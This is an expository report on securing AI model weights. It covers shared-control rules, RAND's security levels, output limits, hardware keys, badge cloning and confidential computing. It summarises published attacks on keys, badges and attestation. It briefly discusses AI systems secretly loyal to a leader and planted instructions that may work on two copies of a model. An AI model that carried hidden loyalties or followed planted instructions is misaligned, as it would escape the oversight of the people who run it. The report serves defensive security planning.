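Phishing, in which an attacker's messages lure people to a fake login page, is a good example. Suppose that in one year out of five, a campaign targets all 20 holders and each has a 5% chance of falling for it. Each holder's average risk is still 1% a year. But the chance that at least two fall for it in the same year rises to 5.3%, about three times the 1.7% in the table. The chance that at least one does falls from 18% to 13%, because the compromises cluster in the same years. A company could therefore see fewer incidents and still have a weaker two-person rule than it thinks. Hardware security keys should stop the ordinary form of this attack, but other attacks can also hit many people at once.

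Shared software creates a similar problem. If every holder uses the same laptop image and the same approval service, a flaw in either may let an attacker impersonate all of them. In the SolarWinds attack, according to Rodriguez and Harris, one compromised software update put backdoors into 18,000 organisations. Suppose there is a 1% annual chance of a flaw that defeats the whole approval system. With 20 holders, the risk under a two-person rule rises from 1.7% to 2.7%. Requiring a third person would then reduce it only to 1.1%, not to the 0.1% in the table. Adding more approvers cannot bring it below 1%, because the flaw defeats them all.

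Careless approval can make a two-person rule almost as weak as a one-person rule. Suppose an attacker controls one holder's account and asks a colleague to approve a malicious request. If colleagues approve one such request in ten without checking, the risk with 20 holders doubles to 3.3%. If the attacker can ask five colleagues in turn without raising suspicion, the risk reaches 8.5%. A refusal should therefore alert someone, and the access service should not let a person whose request has failed simply ask another colleague.

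It seems safer to count two copies of the same AI model as a single holder of root access, even if one makes requests and the other approves them. The log may show two parties, but both copies have the same weights, so a planted instruction that works on one will quite possibly work on the other.

Companies can make approvers more independent by choosing them from different teams, giving them different kinds of device, and making sure that no single administrator controls both accounts. For its fourth security level, RAND recommends a wait of at least 24 hours before a change to the code that controls access to the weights takes effect. This stops an attacker who has taken over several employees' devices from proposing and approving a change overnight. It also makes two compromises several months apart less useful to an attacker, if the company detects and fixes the first before the second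 happens.

### Splitting a key among several people

Under k-of-n control, any k of the n holders can act together, but fewer than k cannot. Software that counts approvals usually enforces this rule, but whoever administers the software may be able to change the rule.

The alternative is to divide the secret, using a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose the secret is a number and any two holders should be able to recover it. A computer marks the number on the vertical axis of a graph, draws a randomly sloping line through it and gives each holder a different point on the line. Any two points determine the line, and therefore the secret, but one point alone reveals nothing because a line could run from it to any number on the axis. To require three holders, the computer uses a curve that takes three points to determine. Real systems use arithmetic in which the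 numbers wrap around, but the principle is the same.

The best-known public example of k-of-n control protects the internet's Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as example.com into numeric addresses. An extension called DNSSEC adds signatures so that computers can detect forged answers, and the chain of signatures starts with a single root key. Anyone who stole the key could forge the start of that chain. According to IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies*, officials and outside volunteers called Trusted Community Representatives usually meet four times a year to sign the next three months' working keys with the root key.

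Each of the two sites that hold the DNS root key has seven officers with smart cards, and at least three must present their cards before a hardware security module containing the key will work. The modules are kept in safes inside locked rooms. According to CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023), each card is locked in its own safe deposit box. The laptop used in the key signing ceremony runs from a read-only disc. Participants follow a detailed script, and witnesses initial each step and record the time.

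If each officer has a 1% chance per year of losing their card to an attacker, and these losses are independent, the chance that an attacker gets three of the seven cards in a year is about 1 in 30,000. If one card were enough, the chance would be nearly 7%. Requiring all seven would protect better against theft, but if each officer has a 10% chance of missing a given date, a ceremony to use the key would fail about half the time, compared with about once in 5,700 attempts when only three are needed.

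Several holders can also be absent at once. Verisign's *2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* reports that the pandemic forced the organisers to replace in-person ceremonies in 2021 and disrupted a plan to change the root key every three years. Even ordinary ceremonies rarely go exactly to plan. In LACNIC's *DNS Root Key Signing*, one officer described a ceremony as the first in two years with no exceptions to the script.

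A training cluster could not depend on a ceremony held every three months, because its hardware fails daily and an engineer with a stalled run can't wait that long. For daily repairs, approval through an access service is the practical form of shared control. A ceremony would suit the few actions at an AI company that are rare and serious enough, such as using the master key that decrypts stored weights or replacing the signing key that issues root certificates.

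### RAND's five security levels

The probability model shows how risk changes with the number of holders, but not what number a company should choose. The most detailed attempt to recommend a number relies on expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 specialists, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies, six government security specialists and six from the information security industry. Only two specialised in insider threats, although the question is largely about insiders.

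The researchers listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the building. They included a method if they found evidence of its use in a real attack, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts said there were unpublished cases. They asked the experts how likely five increasingly capable groups of attackers were to succeed with each method. The experts revised their estimates over several rounds and discussed them in workshops. Most experts commented on only a minority of the methods, and RAND describes the final estimates as a "center of mass" of opinion rather than an average.

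The experts gave criminal syndicates and other attackers at the third level a 60% to 80% chance of success with bribery and extortion, and the most capable states a chance of over 80%. The estimates are for a typical technology company with basic defences, and an attack counts as a success if it brings the thief closer to the weights. Each estimate is for a single operation against a whole company, so it can't replace the 1% annual risk per person in the model. But the estimates suggest that determined attackers can usually find someone who will give in to bribery or extortion.

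RAND used these estimates to define five security levels, each with a list of example measures.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main rules on access to weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Relevant groups of staff, using a password and a second check such as a text message |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | The relevant development team, using hardware security keys |
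| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Numerical limits on people, restricted interfaces and no standing access |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Output limits built into hardware, and no entry for one person or even a pair without further approval |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Isolated storage, and nobody works with the system alone |

At SL2, staff must use a hardware security key for each sensitive action, or at least whenever a short period, such as 60 seconds, has passed since the last check. This limits how long a thief can use a copied session cookie without the physical key, although malware on the engineer's own laptop could still exploit the next time she touches her key.

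SL2 sets no limit on how many people may have access, and RAND notes that it does not cover insider threats. The limits begin at SL3, where up to 100 people may run their own code on the weights through a system that restricts output, up to 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 may make copies. Each copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security.

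RAND gives no calculation for these three limits, which look like a middle ground between the experts' views. In the probability model, if each person has a 1% annual risk of being compromised, groups of 100, 50 and 20 have a 63%, 39.5% and 18% chance of at least one compromise. These figures are less alarming than they look because the other SL3 rules are meant to stop one compromised person from stealing the AI model. For the 20 people who can make copies, the 1.7% chance that at least two are compromised is closer to the real risk.

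These limits cover access to weights. An administrator with root on a server that decrypts the weights can read them whatever her job title, so she should count towards the 50, even though companies often think of root access as a separate list.

### Working on a model without being able to copy it

Most people who use weights in their work need to ask the model questions, train it further or measure something inside it, and they can do this without reading the weight file. SL3 offers three ways to do so.

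The narrowest form of access is a set of functions that the security team has reviewed, such as a service that accepts text and returns the model's answer. For further training, one function could pass data forward through the model and return the result, and another could send corrections back. Reviewers have to consider repeated use as well as single requests, because a program could reassemble the whole model even from a function that reads one weight at a time, by calling it for every weight.

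A more flexible arrangement lets researchers run any code they like on a secure server but limits how much data can come out. RAND suggests keeping the yearly total below 1% of the size of the weights, and gives an example of 400 KB an hour, or nearly 900 bits a second. RAND estimates that a researcher can read only about 100 bits a second, so the limit should not slow someone who just needs to read the results. At 400 KB an hour, copying out a one-terabyte model would take about 285 years.

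RAND's other example, a monthly allowance of 1 GB per researcher and a maximum of 50 accounts, is much looser. Together those accounts could take out 600 GB a year, which is 60% of a one-terabyte model and 60 times RAND's own ceiling. RAND also advises companies to assume that a thief needs no more than a tenth of the file, because compressed or partial copies can still work well. An attacker who controlled all 50 accounts could take that much in two months. Staying under the ceiling would require limiting each account to about 17 MB a month.

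The number of users therefore matters more with personal allowances than with a shared cap, because every extra allowance lets a group of thieves work faster. Under one cap on the whole server, 100 users can leak the weights no faster than ten can, though they will compete for the same output. This makes a longer list of users more acceptable, provided that none of them can change the cap. Someone with root on the machine that enforces it in software probably could. At SL4, RAND moves the limit into hardware, such as a cable with limited capacity, and suggests a ceiling of around 5% of the weights a year across all connections.

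For the heaviest work, staff can read the weights freely in an isolated room, where the computers have no outside connections and nobody may bring in a phone or storage device. Security there depends on door checks and searches rather than on software restrictions. The room becomes expensive if many people need it every day.

SL5 requires stricter isolation but sets a looser limit on volume. It allows up to 50 GB a month to leave an isolated network, after several people have reviewed and approved each transfer. Over a year, that is again 60% of a one-terabyte model, so the protection comes mainly from the reviewers unless the model is far larger.

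### The dispute over numbers

RAND's experts disagreed sharply about how many people should have access. Some said weights cannot be secure unless the number falls to the low tens. Others thought such a cut was unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. RAND does not report how many were on each side, so the limits of 100, 50 and 20 may not reflect a majority view.

They also disagreed about output limits, which some considered extremely useful and cheap, and others ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. They largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and differed over details at SL3. Their views on SL4 and SL5 ranged from thinking SL3 would stop everyone to thinking nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states. They argued most about measures that would slow people down or change how they work together.

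Part of the disagreement is about how much restricting access would hinder the work. In 2024, Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that hundreds of people had access to the weights even at the companies he thought took security most seriously. He accepted that they needed it in some sense. Developers, infrastructure engineers and interpretability researchers (who study what happens inside a model) all work with the weights. Some of the employees RAND interviewed complained about the proposed restrictions. RAND concedes that popular debugging and interpretability software needs full access, so it would not work under any of RAND's three arrangements.

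The restrictions could therefore hold back some of the research into whether a model is safe. Better tools would reduce this problem. For instance, a picture of a graph uses up a lot of a researcher's output allowance, but the server could send just the numbers and her computer could draw the graph. Nevo also noted that people dispute how much interpretability work requires free access to all the weights.

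The probability model partly supports the experts who wanted much shorter lists, but only for people who can copy the weights on their own. Adding a researcher who can extract at most a few megabytes a month adds much less risk than adding another administrator with unrestricted root. A company would probably gain more by moving 200 researchers to a restricted interface than by arguing over whether 40 or 50 of them should keep full access.

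### Newer proposals for the highest levels

In 2024 RAND thought SL5 was not yet achievable. An industry group called the SL5 Task Force aims to make it possible by 2028 or 2029 and has published a first draft of the requirements. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) puts the model weights in "Weight Enclaves", isolated networks that each occupy a single building. Only code that has passed testing and carries an approved signature can run there. Staff can't type commands and experiment interactively, which prevents much of what an engineer normally does with root access.

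The draft sorts staff into five sensitivity levels, with weight custodians at the top. Whenever two people authorise an operation on the weights, at least one must be a custodian. Only custodians can enter the most secure areas without an escort, and at least two authorised people must be present at all times. The draft also includes general NIST advice to rotate approvers, which makes it harder for two people to arrange a theft in advance.

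Thiergart and colleagues apply the same thinking to machines. Two encryption devices from different suppliers must protect data that travels between buildings, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the data. This addresses the shared-software problem, but only for that link. They are less confident about people. Private companies cannot investigate their staff as thoroughly as governments can, and the draft leaves open whether private vetting is good enough for SL5. If it isn't, the 1% in the model may be too low for the people with the most access.

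Isolation also limits training. Any transfer above an enclave's output limit has to use encrypted physical media, so the draft accepts that training one model across several sites may be infeasible.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) covers running a finished model, which is an easier problem than developing one. It proposes purpose-built data centres with one-way data links, fixed software and restricted physical access. Fixed software gives people far fewer reasons to log in as administrators, so the number of root holders could be very small. RAND believes companies could build these centres now with proven technology, and recommends detailed designs and prototypes. But these restrictions make the centres unsuitable for general use, so RAND suggests them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

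Neither approach does much to protect ideas. An output limit relies on the weights being large, and a second approver cannot help once an employee knows the idea. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework to the techniques that make AI systems better. It lists 44 ways to steal such insights and defines five separate levels of protection.

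Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means dividing up information, people and systems so that fewer individuals know the complete method. An engineer might know how one part of the training process works but not how the parts fit together. As in k-of-n control, a thief would need to recruit several people, but a clever engineer may be able to guess the rest of the method from one part, whereas a single point on Shamir's line gives no clue to the secret. At the top two levels, they expect protecting the method to conflict with productivity more than protecting weights does, because the rules would have to cover conversations, documents and travel as well as computers.

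### The danger of too few

A shorter list of people with root access protects better against theft, but perhaps not against misuse by the people in charge. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, argued that advanced AI could help one person or a small group seize power. People who attempt coups have needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some refuse. AI systems that could do the same work might not refuse, especially if trained to be loyal to a particular leader. The report also warned that such loyalties could be secret, and that a few people might gain exclusive access to the most powerful systems.

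Anyone with root access can alter the model and edit the local logs. If only three people have it, and the chief executive chose all three, their colleagues may never learn of any misuse. Giving more people root access makes it more likely that someone notices and objects.

RAND's headcount limits do not resolve this, because the 2024 study covers only theft, not tampering with a model or misusing legitimate interfaces. One of its SL3 rules does help, because it forbids any separate interface that avoids the usual monitoring and restrictions on a sufficiently capable model. This matters because a chief executive with a private, unmonitored version of the model has no need to steal the weights.

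Shared control prevents anyone from stealing or misusing the model alone. But under a 2-of-20 rule, any two holders can act even if the other 18 would have refused. This is a real obstacle for a thief who has bribed one engineer, but it barely hinders an executive with one loyal deputy. Requiring ten approvals would make the executive's plot harder, but no company could run a cluster that way.

A more promising approach is to give root access to few people but let many others see how they use it. For example, only a handful of officers have cards for the DNSSEC ceremony, but IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 59* invited the public to watch a live broadcast and read the draft script beforehand. An AI company could hardly broadcast its security procedures, but it could send a record of every root session to its board or an outside auditor without giving either access to the weights.

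Observers also need time to object. RAND's 24-hour wait at SL4 is partly meant to let several people see a proposed change and block it. A company could apply the same rule to copying weights or weakening a safeguard, with two people approving the action and a wider group able to halt it for review. One obstructive employee could then delay legitimate work, but that seems acceptable because these actions should be rare. At SL4, RAND also recommends that staff know how to report to an outside body, such as the FBI, if they suspect that a senior official is involved in illegitimate access.

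These controls do not work if the same executive appoints the holders, approvers and observers. Rotation helps against two engineers who plan a theft, but not against a manager who chose everyone on the rota. At least one approver for the most serious actions should therefore have a job that does not depend on the requester. That approver could report to the board, although a board can also be loyal to the chief executive.

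Some urgent actions should need fewer people. Under the NIST guidance in the draft SL5 standard, organisations should consider the risks of a two-person rule when public safety may require an immediate response. If a model starts attacking other systems at night, the engineer on duty should be able to stop it alone, though restarting it can wait for a second person's approval.

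## Tests of hardware keys and door badges

Hardware security keys should lower each root holder's risk of compromise, because they stop the usual kind of phishing. The evidence comes from companies that use the keys and from laboratories that have tried to break them. Little of it comes from AI companies, though they use the same devices and login protocol. Researchers have also tested door badges and found many of them easy to copy.

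### Google's deployment to its own staff

*Security Keys* (Lang, Czeskis and colleagues, 2016) describes how Google moved its staff from one-time codes to hardware keys over two years. The company gave more than 50,000 employees about two keys each, because it allotted one to every computer. Most received a tiny model meant to stay in the USB port permanently.

During the study period, 3% of logins with one-time codes failed, while none with keys did. Keys were also faster, and Google's support organisation estimated that switching to them saved thousands of hours a year. The timings for employees came from an arbitrary two-day period, so they may over-represent people who log in often and have had the most practice.

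These figures measure convenience rather than security. Lang and colleagues acknowledged that the keys' main benefit was stopping attacks, and that stopped attacks are hard to count. In 2018, Google, which then had over 85,000 employees, told the journalist Brian Krebs that it had had no reported or confirmed account takeovers since introducing the keys. That is a good record for such an obvious target, but Google did not say how many takeovers it had suffered before, so the record does not show how much the keys helped.

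A hardware key that stays in the laptop protects against remote phishing as well as any other, but someone who steals the laptop also gets the key. For staff with root access to model weights, a separate key is probably worth the extra seconds it takes to use.

### Text codes, phone prompts and keys compared

The best comparison of login methods is *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues, 2019). When a login to a Google account looks suspicious, Google asks for a second proof of identity, such as a code sent by text message or a tap on a phone prompt. The researchers used records of real hijacking attempts from February to May 2018 to count how often the attacker passed each check.

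Bots, which automatically try leaked or guessed passwords, received 300,000 checks. Phishers who had stolen a valid password received 50,867, and attackers who had each singled out one of 214 accounts received 453. The table shows the share of checks that the attackers did not pass, with margins of error in percentage points.

| Check | Bots | Bulk phishing | Targeted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware security key | 100% (±25) | 100% (±28) | Stopped both of 2 |
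| Prompt on a phone | 100% (±1) | 99% (±1) | 90% (±9) |
| Code by text message | 100% (±1) | 96% (±1) | 76% (±6) |
| Code from an app | 100% (±3) | 94% (±7) | Too few cases |
| Naming the last login location | 100% (±28) | 10% (±2) | Too few cases |

Phone prompts did better than text messages, which the researchers think is because a prompt shows the login's location and device type. A victim in Zurich who sees a login from another continent can refuse it. A text message contains only a code, which the victim types into the fake page.

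The 100% figures for hardware keys rest on very few attacks. Judging from the wide margins of error, there were only about 15 bot attempts and a dozen phishing attempts. If 12 attempts all fail, the attackers' true success rate could still be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. There were only two targeted attacks, and a device that failed half the time would still stop both in one case out of four. Google's *New research* (2019) accurately states that "zero users that exclusively use security keys" fell victim to targeted phishing during the investigation, but the published study includes only those two targeted attacks on accounts with keys.

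The study is convincing evidence that phone prompts beat text messages, but its numbers alone are not enough to establish that keys beat phone prompts. A better reason to expect keys to do better is that a browser will not let a fake page use the real site's credential.

Nobody assigned the keys at random, either. Google's software generally picked the strongest check that the account's owner should be able to pass, so it asked for a key only from people who had enrolled one. Such people were unusual, since under 10% of active Google accounts used any two-factor login, according to slides in Swiss Cyber Storm's *The Anatomy of Account Takeover* (2018). Key owners may be more careful than other users, which would make the keys look more effective than they are, or they may attract more skilled attackers, which would make the keys look less effective.

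The percentages also count attackers who skipped a check as stopped by it. Phishers skipped 38% of text-message checks and 45% of phone prompts, and some of them may have got in another way. Measured per account, Google's defences blocked 92% of attacks that began with phishing, less than the figure for either phone method alone.

The people behind the targeted attacks may not resemble those who would try to steal model weights. Google described "hack for hire" groups that charge about $750 to break into one account and keep trying for a month or more. A state that wanted a frontier model could spend far more than that on targeting each administrator.

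Doerfler and colleagues also found that legitimate users who already used two-factor login passed 67% of security key requests, compared with 82% for text codes and 76% for phone prompts. Nobody who used a key failed the check. In the remaining cases, users gave up or chose another method, probably in many cases because they didn't have the key with them. A company that requires keys therefore has to decide what to do when an engineer leaves hers at home.

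### One phishing campaign, two companies

In July 2022, similar text messages reached staff at Twilio, which provides messaging services to other businesses, and Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure. The messages linked to copies of each company's login page.

Cloudflare (2022) reported that at least 76 of its employees received phishing messages in under a minute. The attackers had registered the fake login page's web address less than 40 minutes earlier, too recently for the company's monitoring to detect it. Three employees entered their passwords. The page sent these to the attackers immediately and then prompted the employees for a one-time code, so that the attackers could use it before it expired. But Cloudflare's staff used hardware keys instead of codes. The company's logs show that login attempts with the correct password failed because the attackers could not complete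 the key check.

At Twilio, some employees also entered their credentials, and the attackers got into internal administrative tools. Twilio's *Incident Report* (2022) at first counted about 125 customers whose data the attackers had accessed, then 163 two weeks later and 209 by the end of the investigation. The attackers also added their own devices to the accounts of 93 users of Authy, Twilio's app for generating login codes. Twilio then gave hardware keys to all its employees.

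This is a comparison of two companies, not an experiment, and the companies differed in more than their login devices. Cloudflare's staff began reporting the messages almost immediately, and within about three minutes the company had confirmed that its work devices were blocking the fake site. Twilio did not publish how many employees entered passwords. Each company wrote its own account, and Cloudflare used its post to promote products it sells.

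Cloudflare's logs are stronger evidence than the comparison with Twilio. Training and website filtering had failed for three people, and the attackers tried their passwords on the real system. The hardware key blocked the logins. The case involves only three passwords, but it shows the key working against a real attacker, which Google's clean record cannot show.

After the victim entered the code, the fake page also tried to download a program that would let the attackers control the victim's computer remotely. No Cloudflare employee reached that step, and the company said its laptop security would have blocked the installation. If it had not, the attackers could have waited for an employee to log in with her key and then used her open session.

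### Copying a hardware key in the laboratory

The secret inside a security key should never leave it, but a chip gives off faint electromagnetic signals that vary with its calculations. In a side-channel attack, someone records these signals to work out the secret.

In *A Side Journey to Titan*, Lomne and Roche (2021) copied a credential from Google's Titan security key by measuring its chip's electromagnetic emissions. In their scenario, a thief steals the victim's password, then takes her Titan for several hours without her noticing. He opens the case, places a probe over the chip and asks the device to sign thousands of login challenges. Each signature uses a fresh random number, and the emissions reveal part of that number. After 6,000 signatures, Lomne and Roche had enough of this partial information to calculate the private key for one account. The thief could then return the device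 and log in to that account without it.

The equipment cost about €10,000. The researchers took more than four months to find the flaw but estimated that an expert could repeat the attack in under a day. Returning the device unnoticed could be harder than copying it. They softened the glued plastic case with a hot-air gun, separated it with a scalpel, and left finding a way to open it undamaged for future work.

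A server can sometimes detect a copied key. The key adds one to a counter each time it signs, and the original and the copy both continue from the same number. After the thief logs in, the owner's key may send a number the server has already seen, and the server can lock the account. This limits the thief to roughly one login, though one login could be enough to copy model weights.

Google responded that the attack does not materially weaken Titan's protection against remote attackers, according to PortSwigger's *This NXP side-channel attack can clone Google Titan 2FA keys*. Lomne and Roche largely agreed, saying that an affected key is still far safer than none, but they advised people who face attackers this determined to switch to another model.

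In September 2024, Roche published a second attack, EUCLEAK, on an Infineon chip used in the YubiKey 5. One step in the chip's signature calculation took slightly longer for some secret numbers than for others. This time the thief needed about $11,000 of equipment and only a few minutes of recording, but still had to open the device and have the victim's login details. The flaw went undetected for 14 years and through about 80 high-level security certifications, so a certificate is limited evidence that a chip resists such attacks.

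According to GCVE's *FKIE_CVE-2024-45678* (2024), the flaw affects YubiKey 5 devices with firmware older than version 5.7.0. Owners cannot update a YubiKey's firmware, so a company that wants to remove the risk has to buy new keys. The flaw also affects older versions of the YubiHSM 2, a small hardware security module. The flaw in the YubiHSM 2 may matter more, because a module can hold a signing key for a whole company, while a staff member's YubiKey holds only her own credentials.

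Kondziela (2025), in *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks*, described an attempt by the security firm NCC Group to repeat EUCLEAK in two weeks. He made the probe from thin cable and captured the signal that leaks the secret, but ran out of time before recovering a private key. The summary on the firm's website says the team replicated the attack, which is more than the full report claims. The attempt still suggests that a skilled team can quickly repeat much of a two-year research project once the method is public.

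Kondziela also had to simulate the touch that the device requires for each login, and did so with a small switch and about 30 cm of wire. The touch requirement therefore does not stop someone who has the device on a workbench.

For most staff these attacks are a minor concern, because phishing is much easier. They matter more for the few people with root access to model weights, particularly since a dishonest colleague may find it easy to borrow a key from a desk. If one of those keys has been missing for an afternoon, the company should replace it, even if it turns up, and delete its public key from the account so that any copy stops working.

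### Pushing a login down to a weaker method

An attacker who can't defeat a hardware key can try to make the login service offer a weaker method. In August 2025, the security firm Proofpoint showed that a fake page could do this with Microsoft's login service by making the victim's browser appear not to support security keys. The service then offered another method, which the attacker could intercept. Proofpoint had not seen criminals use the technique. It works only if the account has a weaker method enrolled, as many do in case the owner loses the key.

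In July 2025 the security firm Expel reported an attack that appeared to get past security keys by having the victim scan a code with her phone. Expel later withdrew the claim, because the phone has to be near the computer that is logging in and the evidence showed only that the attacker had got past the password. Early reports that someone has "bypassed" hardware keys deserve some caution, since the details often show that the attacker avoided the keys without defeating them.

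Removing the weaker login methods prevents downgrades. Doerfler and colleagues reported that, in the 2018 data, Google did not let anyone who failed a check switch to a weaker class of check, even though this could lock out the real owner. A company can go further and accept only hardware keys from its administrators. It then needs spare keys and a strict process for replacing lost ones, so that an attacker can't get around the key requirement through the help desk.

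### Copying a door badge

Badges vary much more than security keys. The simplest common type, which works at 125 kHz, sends the same number to any reader that comes close enough to power it. It contains no secret, so anyone who records the number can write it to a blank card. In 2013, Francis Brown of the security firm Bishop Fox showed that a modified commercial reader, small enough to hide in a bag, could collect these numbers from up to about three feet away, even if the badge was in the victim's pocket.

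The MIFARE Classic, a card from the 1990s that became very common in offices and public transport, uses a secret key, but its encryption was the manufacturer's own design, with keys of only 48 bits. Researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands published how the encryption worked, along with several weaknesses, in 2008. Garcia and colleagues described an attack in *Wirelessly Pickpocketing a Mifare Classic Card* in 2009 that needs access only to the card and recovers a key in under a second of computing time.

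Manufacturers then sold versions that resisted the known attacks. In 2024, Philippe Teuwen of the security firm Quarkslab found that one of these, from the Chinese company Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics, had a hidden key that was the same on every card. Anyone who knew this key could copy a card after a few minutes' access to it. Buyers may not know they have this chip, because it works as a substitute for the original.

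Newer cards are much harder to copy than those whose number can be read in a corridor. They use standard encryption and answer a fresh challenge each time, much as a security key does. A recording of one visit doesn't open the door on the next, so a thief has to get the secret out of the chip. Oswald and Paar did this in 2011 with an early version of one such card, the MIFARE DESFire, using about $3,000 of equipment and seven hours of measurements. The manufacturer had already released a newer version by then.

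In a relay attack, one thief stands near an employee and another stands at the door, and their devices pass radio messages between the employee's badge and the reader. Better encryption does not stop this, because the real badge is answering a real challenge from the reader. Some recent cards measure how quickly the answer comes back, which makes a relay harder, but only if the reader also checks the time.

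The rest of the door system can also undo the benefit of a better card. Companies often replace badges gradually and leave the readers accepting both kinds, so an attacker may be able to get in with a copy in the old format. A login service that falls back to text messages has the same fault. Many readers also send the badge number to the door controller unencrypted over an older kind of wiring, and someone who gets behind the reader can record it. A company that buys new cards for a room that stores model weights should check the wiring and turn off the old format.

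### Lent badges, open doors and fingerprints

Even a well-designed card can't show who is carrying it. An employee can lend her badge to a friend, or ask a colleague to scan it while she is elsewhere, as a Google engineer did in a theft case covered in a later section. The log then wrongly records that she entered, and the entry looks the same as a real one.

Tailgating, in which someone follows an authorised person through an open door, doesn't require a badge. Many people will hold a door for a stranger carrying a box. Training may help a little, but it isn't a reliable control because it asks staff to be rude to someone who is probably a colleague. A turnstile or a pair of doors that admits one person at a time works better, especially with a guard watching. These slow everyone down, so a company might use them only for the machine rooms.

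A fingerprint or face check makes lending a badge much harder, and a copied card is no longer enough to get in. The check works best in addition to a badge, because the reader then compares the person only with the badge holder's record. Suppose that comparison wrongly accepts 0.01% of strangers. If the reader instead searches the records of 500 employees for any match, it will wrongly accept about 5%.

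People can also fake fingerprints. In 2020, Cisco's Talos security group made copies with a 3D printer and a budget of about $2,000, and fooled the sensors it tested about 80% of the time on average. It tested mostly phones and laptops rather than door readers, and making each copy was slow. Unlike a badge, a leaked fingerprint can't be replaced.

Biometric readers are computers, so they can have software flaws. In 2024, Kaspersky reported 24 flaws in a biometric terminal made by the Chinese company ZKTeco, including one that could let a visitor in with a specially made QR code. A fingerprint check also doesn't stop a second person from following the first through the door.

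### What attackers can use instead

Even if an attacker can't defeat the hardware key and no weaker login remains, he can still take over the employee's session after she logs in. Lang and colleagues assumed from the start that malware on a laptop could do this. Requiring the key again for each sensitive action, as RAND recommends from SL2 up, gives the attacker less time. But the key has no screen, so he may be able to change what the employee is approving when she touches it.

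Intruders can also get around hardware keys by using credentials that no person uses. In November 2023, an intruder got into Cloudflare's internal wiki, bug tracker and source code system. Cloudflare reported in February 2024 that the intruder had used one access token and three service account passwords, all stolen in an earlier breach at Okta, its login provider. Cloudflare had replaced many credentials after that breach but missed these four because it wrongly believed they were unused. Its employees' hardware keys did not stop the intruder because these credentials worked without one. Cloudflare then replaced more than 5,000 other credentials.

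## Shielding model weights from a machine's own administrators

Login keys and approvals limit who gets root access to a machine, but not what that person can then read. Encrypting the stored weights helps only until someone runs the model. The machine then has to decrypt the weights into memory so the processor can calculate with them, and an administrator with root can normally read that memory.

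Confidential computing is meant to keep a program's data secret even from an administrator with root access. The processor encrypts the protected program's memory with a key that the rest of the machine never receives, so an administrator who reads that memory gets only scrambled data. RAND recommended the technique for model weights in its 2024 study.

### How a protected server gets the weights

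Cloud companies usually run their customers' work in virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software. A program called a hypervisor runs several of them on one physical server, and whoever controls the hypervisor can normally read everything inside them. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP are processor features that protect a whole virtual machine from the hypervisor. SGX, an older Intel feature, protects a single program.

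A large model also needs accelerators, so the protection has to cover them. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how a protected virtual machine works with Nvidia's chips, and Bicakci's *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) sets out the checks that a remote party makes. If a developer wants to hide a model's weights from the server's administrators, the process would go roughly as follows.

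1. The developer encrypts the weights and puts the decryption key on a separate key server. The encrypted file can go on ordinary storage, because a copy is useless without the key.
2. An administrator starts a protected virtual machine from a software image that the developer has approved. The processor encrypts its memory and calculates a "measurement", a digest that changes if anyone alters the software.
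3. The GPU (the accelerator) starts in its own confidential mode. The links between processor and GPU, and between one GPU and another, carry only encrypted data.
4. The virtual machine asks the key server for the decryption key. The key server sends back a fresh random value, and the processor returns an attestation, a signed statement that contains the measurement and that value. The GPU provides an attestation too.
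5. The key server checks that the signatures trace back to the chip makers and that the measurement matches approved software. It also checks the random value, so that nobody can reuse an old attestation.
6. If everything matches, the key server sends the decryption key over an encrypted connection that ends inside the virtual machine, which then decrypts the weights and loads them onto the GPU.

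The server's administrator can still switch the machine off or delete the encrypted file. Such designs usually aren't meant to prevent this, and *PAL*M* (2026), which combines Intel's TDX with Nvidia's H100 chip, explicitly leaves it out of scope. Confidential computing therefore protects much better against theft than sabotage.

The virtual machine also has its own operating system and root account, and memory encryption does not protect against someone who logs in there. The approved image should therefore have no remote login or debugging tools. To fix a fault, engineers then have to build a new image, get it approved and restart. That is tolerable for a service running a finished model, but much harder for researchers who change their code several times a day.

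### Who could still get the weights

The developer has to trust the chip maker. Each processor signs attestations with its own secret, and the maker vouches for the processor. If the maker vouched for a fake processor, willingly or not, the fake would pass the key server's checks. Secrets can also leak from genuine chips. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, a paper from May 2026, describes a software-only attack that extracted the root secret behind attestation on AMD's EPYC Milan processors.

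The key server's administrators are another risk. Someone with root there might read the decryption keys or add her own software to the approved list. Confidential computing has moved the problem to a different machine, but this is still an improvement because a key server does one simple job and rarely changes, whereas a training cluster has thousands of machines that constantly need repairs. A handful of people could run the key server under a strict two-person rule.

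Whoever approves the software can also expose the weights. If an approved image contains a hidden function that uploads them, attestation will still correctly confirm that the approved image is running. Approvers therefore need to see the source code and check that the image was built from it, and the build pipeline needs as much protection as the key server. Bicakci makes a similar distinction about using AI to score grant applications, where attestation can establish which model produced a score but not whether the score was fair.

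Attestation also provides little evidence of where a machine is. A study led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying an attestation to an encrypted connection, and none stopped an attacker from diverting the connection, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). A client could verify a genuine server and then encrypt its data for a malicious one. The flaw affected Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp, among others. A key server with the same weakness might check a genuine machine but send the decryption key to an impostor.

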